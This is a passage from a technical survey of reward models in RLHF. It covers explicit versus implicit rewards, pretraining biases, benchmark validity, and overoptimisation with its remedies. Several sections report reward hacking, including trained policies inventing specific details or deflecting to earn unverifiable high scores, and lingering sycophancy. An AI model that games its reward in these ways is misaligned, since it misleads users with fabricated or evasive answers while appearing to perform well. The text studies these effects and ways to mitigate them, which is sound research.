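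Jian and colleagues' proposed correction, PaTaRM, keeps the written judgement. The reward model writes criteria suited to the prompt and scores each response against them. Training rewards it for scoring the preferred response above the other response's average score. When the reward models picked the best of eight responses from the small model Qwen3-4B, PaTaRM's choices won 20.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 14.7% for the Bradley–Terry model's choices and 14.2% for random choices. With responses from GPT-4o mini, both reward models reached 59.9% and random choices 57.9%, so PaTaRM's advantage over the Bradley–Terry model did not carry over to the stronger generator.

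Written judgements also let researchers check a reward model's reasons. In an example from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), someone is upset about freezing during a presentation. A reward model correctly preferred the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but its written reason was that the reply used bullet points. Lai and colleagues measured how often correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, and compared two reward models with almost the same accuracy.

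| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B / RRM-32B | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B / RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% / 74.7% | 40.0% / 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% / 88.5% | 20.1% / 36.7% |
| PPE Preference | 65.2% / 65.1% | 36.9% / 62.4% |

Two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, were each used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The learned reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The reward models differ in size and training as well as in the reasons they generate, so this comparison alone does not prove that bad reasons caused the collapse.

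Rewarding a 14-billion-parameter model only for correct verdicts increased its share of wrong reasons on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align rewards a correct verdict only when the reason also matches a reference explanation, and this cut the share to 29.2%. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 was slightly higher than with verdict-only training (76.3% compared with 75.5%), and policies trained with the new reward model did better in mathematics, science, coding and general tasks. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, so the method partly measures agreement with Gemini. The written reason may also not be what determined the verdict.

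### Explicit and implicit rewards

A DPO-trained policy also serves as a reward model, scoring each response by its implicit reward β log(π/π_ref). An explicit reward model can start from the same language model and use the same comparisons and loss, but it computes the score from the network's internal representation of the whole response.

In 2024, Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit rewards on each of three datasets, using models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested them on five other datasets each time. On new pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of experiments, which is about even. On the other datasets, it was more accurate more than 90% of the time, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and up to 7% lower. The choice of reward also affected policies. Two more rounds of DPO raised a DPO model's AlpacaEval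 score from 10.1% to 13.9% when the explicit reward labelled the new pairs, and to 11.1% when the implicit reward did.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trace the gap to how each reward depends on individual words. In the simplest case, each response is one token and training changes only the network's final layer. The explicit reward is w·h(x, y), where h(x, y) is the network's representation of the prompt and response together and w is a list of weights. Training on a comparison between a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l moves w in the direction of h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l). This raises the reward of any response whose representation resembles that of the preferred one, even if the words are different.

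For the implicit reward, what matters is

log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) = h(x)·(u_w − u_l),

where u_w and u_l are the final-layer weights for the two tokens. The term that makes the probabilities sum to one has cancelled, so the comparison changes only these two sets of weights. If raters always prefer "yes" to "no", training changes nothing about "sure" and "never". Their implicit rewards stay equal, and accuracy on that pair is 50%, counting ties as half.

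With longer responses, the effect can be worse than no learning. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of others that would fit in its place, which are often synonyms. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward to prefer four phrasings of agreement over four of disagreement. Both learned the original phrasings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still 100% accurate, but the implicit reward was only 2% accurate.

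This test is extreme because it uses so few phrasings. The next table shows average accuracy on more realistic data for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In these runs, the researchers trained the whole network.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
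| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward handled new wording better, as the theory predicts, but the implicit reward did ten points better on mathematics and code after training on chat. The mechanism does not explain this result, and Razin and colleagues leave it open. The result also limits Lin and colleagues' conclusion, since their shifted datasets covered conversation, question answering and summaries but not mathematics or code. After training on mathematics, both kinds of reward were almost perfectly accurate on similar problems but had learned nothing useful about chat and code.

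Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward does not have to learn to write good responses in order to recognise them, so the greater difficulty of writing them does not explain why implicit rewards are less accurate. An implicit reward can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct responses by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ = β, a policy that finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts could meet this condition while still finding fewer than three in a billion. In a test with routes that visit every point of a network once, the implicit reward identified the valid route 99.3% of the time, but the same model never produced one. The difficulty of writing good responses may still explain why DPO policies are worse, as *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* suggested.

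### What a reward model inherits from pretraining

When the comparisons don't determine a reward, its values depend on the model that training started from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma scored forms of "Love" highest and the one built on Llama scored forms of "Freedom" highest.

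Gemma reward models ranked words about relationships higher than Llama reward models did, while Llama reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher. The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction training.

Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data would remove the difference between reward models built on different base models. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Across runs of different sizes, it took about 100,000 comparisons to largely remove the difference. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. Public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons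 also kept a large difference, but their training method was designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its biases as well.

This persistence may be partly due to poor connectivity in the comparison data. Few comparisons of ordinary chatbot responses bear on whether love is greater than freedom, so reward functions that rank the two differently can fit the data almost equally well. In a linear model, gradient descent never changes the weights along any direction in which the compared responses do not differ, so the weights keep their initial values along it.

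If the policy starts from the same language model, the bias can enter through both the reward and the KL penalty. But the tests used one-word answers and the average difference was moderate, so they do not show how much of the bias a user would notice in a full response.

### Benchmarks and the policies that follow

Most reward-model benchmarks measure accuracy on fixed sets of responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response from four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best in the paper, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as answering without the letter u.

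GPT-5 reached 93.4% on the paired version that Lai and colleagues used, but scores on pairs are not comparable with scores on sets of four responses. A model that ranked each pair correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would rank the correct response above all three others only 73% of the time.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, and for every base model they tried, combining two preference datasets gave a better average score than using either alone. The base model mattered most in mathematics, where reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B outperformed those built on Llama 3.1 70B.

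How well these scores predict results depends on how the developer uses the reward. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. This task closely resembles the benchmark, and the reward models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

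In PPO training, however, a higher benchmark score did not reliably produce a better policy. The researchers used 17 reward models to train a policy that initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, with average scores close to DPO's 60.3. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave much worse results because they came from a different base model than the policy, or because their training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

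Other studies also find that benchmark scores are weakly linked to policy quality among good reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between the top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench and the quality of the policies trained with them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that better reward models scored higher overall, but a higher score did not guarantee a better policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which uses criteria tailored to individual users, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with policy quality than those of other benchmarks.

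A mismatch between benchmark and training prompts cannot fully explain why reward model accuracy correlates weakly with policy improvement. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*) trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and measured the reward models' accuracy on the same prompts used to train the policies. A gold reward model defined the true reward. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

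Their explanation is that accuracy counts all ranking errors equally, while their effects on training differ. In the simplest case, where each response has its own parameter, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty changes that parameter at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward).

An error on a response that the policy almost never gives therefore has little effect, and the exact score of a response well below average also matters little. Some errors even help. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 0.001, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 0.1, and the rest have reward −1. The parameter of the mediocre response initially rises 89 times as fast as that of the best, and the policy can stay close to the mediocre response for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1, the policy would move directly towards the best one.

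Shang and colleagues adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors in which every rejected response scores below the policy's current average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain better, but the correlations remained weak. It also depends on the policy, so a single public ranking cannot cover every policy. Malik and colleagues likewise advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of using the published reward model directly.

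## What happens when the policy is optimised against a learned reward

A benchmark tests a reward model on responses chosen without regard to its scores. Training the policy makes high-scoring responses more common, so the reward model overrates a larger share of the trained policy's responses than of a random sample.

### One bad response in ten thousand

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response with probability 0.0001. Its true reward is −5, but its learned reward is +10. Every other response has a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 0. Over the reference policy's responses, the mean squared error is only 0.0001 × 15² ≈ 0.02. With β = 1, the formula for π⋆ gives the bad response a probability of

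0.0001 × e¹⁰ / (0.0001 × e¹⁰ + 0.9999) ≈ 2.20 / 3.20 ≈ 0.69.

The mean learned reward rises to 6.9, while the mean true reward falls to −3.4. The KL penalty does not prevent this, because the penalty for always giving the bad response is log(10,000) ≈ 9.2, which is less than that response's learned reward.

Ordinary checks would probably miss the error. A set of 10,000 comparisons contains 20,000 responses, so the bad one would appear about twice. It would almost certainly lose both comparisons, but its wrong score would raise the average loss only from 0.693 to 0.695.

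The probability that a language model gives any particular long response is usually far below one in ten thousand. The example is more realistic for a class of responses that share a trait, such as answers that cite an invented source.

### Low error without low regret

Regret is the shortfall in a policy's true reward compared with the best policy. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show how a low average error can coexist with high regret. Let e be the learned reward minus the true reward. Reweighting the reference policy's responses and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

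|E_π[e]| = |E_ref[(π/π_ref) e]| ≤ C √E_ref[e²], where C = √E_ref[(π/π_ref)²].

In the example, C is about 69 and the root-mean-square error is 0.15. Their product, 10.3, equals the gap between the learned and true mean rewards, so the inequality can't be improved without further assumptions.

The average error can also be much smaller without reducing the damage. If the bad response had a reference probability of one in a billion and a learned reward of 21.5, the mean squared error would be 0.0000007, but the optimised policy would still give that response a probability of 0.69.

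The guarantee depends mainly on coverage, which is good when C is small. Language models give every response some probability, so C is finite, but it can be very large. In the earlier example of 100-token responses, the average squared probability ratio was 8,100, which makes C equal to 90. A root-mean-square error of 0.01 could then become an error of 0.9 in the mean reward. Tang and colleagues' rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this guarantees almost nothing. Preference labels also usually aren't enough to determine the squared error.

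This bound is one part of a larger bound on the gap between a policy's measured objective and its true one. The measurement uses n prompts with m responses each and clips the log-ratio ℓ = log(π/π_ref) to between −τ and τ, as developers often do to keep rare extreme values from destabilising training. For a policy fixed in advance, the larger bound is the sum of three terms and holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

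| Source of error | Bound | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | (1 + 2βτ)(√(log(4/δ)/2n) + √(log(4/δ)/2nm)) | More prompts and responses |
| Reward shift | C √E_ref[e²] | A better reward model, or training data closer to the policy's responses |
| KL clipping | β E_π[max(\|ℓ\| − τ, 0)] | A higher τ |

With 10,000 prompts, four responses each, β = 0.1, τ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is 0.04. Developers usually choose a policy after seeing some results, so PAC-Bayes theory adds a term for how much the choice depends on the data. Picking one of 100 fixed checkpoints raises the sampling term only to 0.07. If the weights are trained on the same prompts, the extra term can be very large, because it measures how far billions of weights have moved from a distribution fixed beforehand.

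Clipping can also weaken the penalty where it matters most. In the rare-response example, setting τ to 5 reduces the penalty for always giving the bad response from 9.2 to 5. That policy's objective value then rises from 0.8 to 5.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when a KL penalty can protect the true reward. They write the learned reward as V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential function of x.

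Suppose that under the reference policy, the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, so its mean is 2. A new policy raises the probability of errors above t to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before.

| t | Chance of an error above t, reference | Chance under the new policy | KL divergence | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One in a million | 1% | 0.08 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | One in a trillion | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 22 |

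As t grows, the learned reward stays about 20 higher while the KL divergence falls towards zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, it hardly changes, because the policy almost always behaves as before. No value of β prevents this, since the sum Z in the formula for π⋆ is infinite for every β. If the error were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.00015 could raise the mean error by at most 0.02.

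Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. For example, if V and X are normal with standard deviations v and s, optimisation raises the mean of V by v²/β and the mean of X by s²/β. The error wastes part of the KL budget but does not lower the true reward.

This reassuring result depends on the error being independent of response quality. In the rare-response example, the error is bounded and therefore light-tailed, but the true reward still collapses because the overestimate falls on a bad response. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality.

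Heavy tails seem less of a concern for current language models. A model with a limited response length can give only finitely many responses, so its rewards are bounded, although they could still behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the relevant range. The researchers scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B and found that the rewards were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Giving the best one 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 but raise the mean reward by only about 0.02. Tests on random tokens were less clear, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed.

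### The damage in recent experiments

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small policies against learned rewards and judged the results with separate gold models. Their baseline, Dr.GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The table shows win rates against reference responses, with the last two columns giving results for remedies discussed below.

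| Task and policy | Before RL | Dr.GRPO | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

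Ordinary training made both policies worse on general instructions but brought large gains for the Qwen models on summaries. For Pythia 1B, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50% as the KL divergence grew, and the gold reward peaked at a divergence of about 100 before declining. The researchers tuned every method using the gold win rate, which a developer without a gold model could not do, so the damage in ordinary use may be greater.

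Policies learn different exploits depending on the reward model they are trained against. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), policies trained against one reward model invented specific details, while those trained against another deflected. In both cases, the policies learned to produce output that the reward model scored highly but could not verify. Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, persisted but did not grow.

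These experiments show that overoptimisation still occurs with 2026 methods. They do not measure how much quality the largest commercial models lose to it.

### A stronger or different penalty

Raising β from 1 to 2 in the rare-response example cuts the bad response's probability from 0.69 to 0.015. But a larger β also limits improvements that the reward model has scored correctly. To include this effect, suppose a tenth of the reference policy's responses have a true and learned reward of 2, while the rest of the example stays the same.

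Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence is too weak a penalty. Reward error can grow in proportion to C, which depends on squared probability ratios, whereas the KL divergence depends on their logarithms. They add a chi-squared penalty and maximise

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (β/2)(C² − 1).

The optimal ratio z = π/π_ref then satisfies β(z + log z) = r − ν, where ν is the same for every response to a prompt. At high rewards, z grows roughly in proportion to r/β instead of exponentially.

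| β | Bad response, KL only | True reward, KL only | Bad response, both penalties | True reward, both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.40 | 0.0004 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.57 | −2.48 | 0.0009 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −5.00 | 0.002 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | −5.00 | 0.009 | 1.94 |

The reference policy earns 0.20 and the best policy earns 2. With the KL penalty alone, the optimised policy earns at most about 0.40, whatever the value of β.

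The example suits the chi-squared penalty because good responses are common in it. If the only good response had a reward of 2 and a reference probability of 0.001, and there were no errors, the KL penalty with β = 0.1 would let its probability rise to almost 1. Adding the chi-squared penalty would limit it to 0.02.

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, applies both penalties by replacing the log-ratio in the DPO loss with the ratio plus its logarithm, and by clipping extreme differences. They prove that it competes with any policy the data cover well, whereas DPO needs coverage of every policy it might choose. The error bound still grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the proof assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy and that the comparisons are between responses from the reference policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization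 without knowing the data distribution* (2026) removes the need to know the distribution the data came from, but its guarantees cover only finite sets of prompts and responses.

In a summarisation test with Pythia 1B, GPT-4o judged how often each method beat a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
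| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods performed almost equally well with standard settings. χPO was more robust to a poor choice of β or too much training, although its win rate also fell after four passes at the higher β.

Another option is to periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy during training. This worked better than weakening the KL penalty in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The paper's explanation is that training settles in flat regions of the learned reward, where that reward tends to be more accurate, and the new reference keeps the policy there.

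None of these penalties corrects the errors in the learned reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a KL limit only restricts which policies training can choose from when it maximises that reward, and argues for correcting the reward itself.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

An ensemble corrects the reward by training several reward models and treating their disagreement as a warning. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common ways of combining the scores from one formula,

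r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the expectation is over the plausible rewards for a response. A very large β gives the mean score, and β close to zero gives the lowest. If the plausible rewards are normally distributed, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose ten reward models score the rare bad response, eight of them at +10 and two at −5. With β = 1, the rules give:

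| Rule | Combined reward |
|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0 |
| Exact formula | −3.4 |
| Lowest score | −5.0 |
| Mean minus variance/2β | −13.0 |

Even taking the mean of the ten scores cuts the bad response's probability from 0.69 to 0.10, and the other rules cut it to nearly zero. The variance rule gives the response a lower score than any of the ten models does, because the scores are far from normally distributed. But if all ten models overestimate the response equally, the variance is zero and every rule returns +10.

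Hahami and colleagues give no experimental results, and they stress that the formula is useful only if the estimated uncertainty is calibrated. A variance estimated from five reward models has a typical relative error of about 71%.

In Ono and colleagues' tests, an ensemble of three reward models with a variance penalty did better than Dr.GRPO on general instructions but worse on summaries. The three models were each smaller than the single reward model to keep the total size similar, although using larger ones did not help Pythia 1B. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, an ensemble drawn from different model families and a length penalty each reduced judged quality compared with doing nothing.

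SignCert-PO, the method that Ono and colleagues propose, needs only one reward model. A response's advantage A is its learned reward minus the average for the group. If the reward model gets the sign of A wrong, the update makes a bad response more likely or a good one less likely. The method calculates how far the reward model's final-layer weights would have to move to reverse the sign:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

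where h lists the response's features and h̄ is the group average. It then multiplies the response's contribution to the update by 1 − ε/Δ. For example, two responses might each have an advantage of 0.5 but lie at distances of 1 and 5 from the average features. With ε = 0.08, their weights are 0.84 and 0.20.

This helped a lot where the reward model was weak, as the table of win rates shows. The KL penalty was still necessary, because the gold reward still collapsed at β = 0.001. The method also can't detect an error that the reward model makes with a wide margin, such as a learned reward of +10 that would persist under any small change in the weights.

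### Refreshing the reward model

New comparisons can correct errors that all the reward models share. In the rare-response example, the original 10,000 comparisons included the bad response about twice. After optimisation, about 43 of every 100 pairs from the new policy contain the bad response and an ordinary one. Raters would prefer the ordinary one 99.3% of the time, so a small batch would expose the error.

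Gao and colleagues predicted how much repeated refreshing would help. If training covers a total distance d = √KL in k equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage, their formula for PPO becomes

d(a − b log d + b log k).

With a = 1, b = 0.2 and d = 10, the predicted gold reward is 5.4 with one reward model, 7.6 with three and 8.6 with five. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the distances can be summed across stages, so it can't hold for very large k.

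*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested refreshing the reward model over several rounds, using a gold reward model. Overoptimisation diminished over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three, and some overoptimisation remained. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, though it limited how much the policy could improve.

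A developer with few trusted judgements can also use them to penalise exploitation directly. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, frequent audits with small fines raised judged quality, but rare audits with large fines barely changed it, even though the expected fine was the same.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Reducing errors in the learned reward does not guarantee that the policy improves faster. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training also depends on reward variance, which is how much the learned reward varies across the current policy's responses. A reward model that scores three likely responses at 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 may rank them perfectly, but such small differences give the policy only a weak training signal.

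They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least inversely proportional to the cube root of the initial reward variance, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. For policies with a separate parameter for each response, they also construct cases in which training is arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with a very inaccurate one. Training with the inaccurate model is fast because it gives one good response a much higher reward than all the others.

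To test this, they trained Pythia 2.8B with seven rewards, using a gold model as the true reward. They put all the rewards on the same overall scale, so the differences in variance came from how well each one separated the policy's responses. Four of the seven were:

| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
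| Learned from other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True ranking with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the last reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. In the first two passes over the prompts, training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. With only seven rewards, these correlations are imprecise, and the researchers made the slowest reward artificially.

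The reward model's accuracy still matters in longer training. With learned rewards, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment, which used public reward models, the model with the highest variance raised the learned reward most, but the true reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between starting policies.

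Reward variance also helps explain why overoptimisation often appears late. In the original rare-response example, the learned reward has a variance of only 0.01 under the reference policy. Suppose exact gradient training without a KL penalty adjusts one parameter for the bad response and one shared by all the others. The bad response eventually reaches a probability of one half, but its probability is below 1% for about 99% of the training time up to that point. Stopping early would avoid most of the harm, but the average learned reward would give little warning, since it is still only 0.1 when the bad response reaches 1%.
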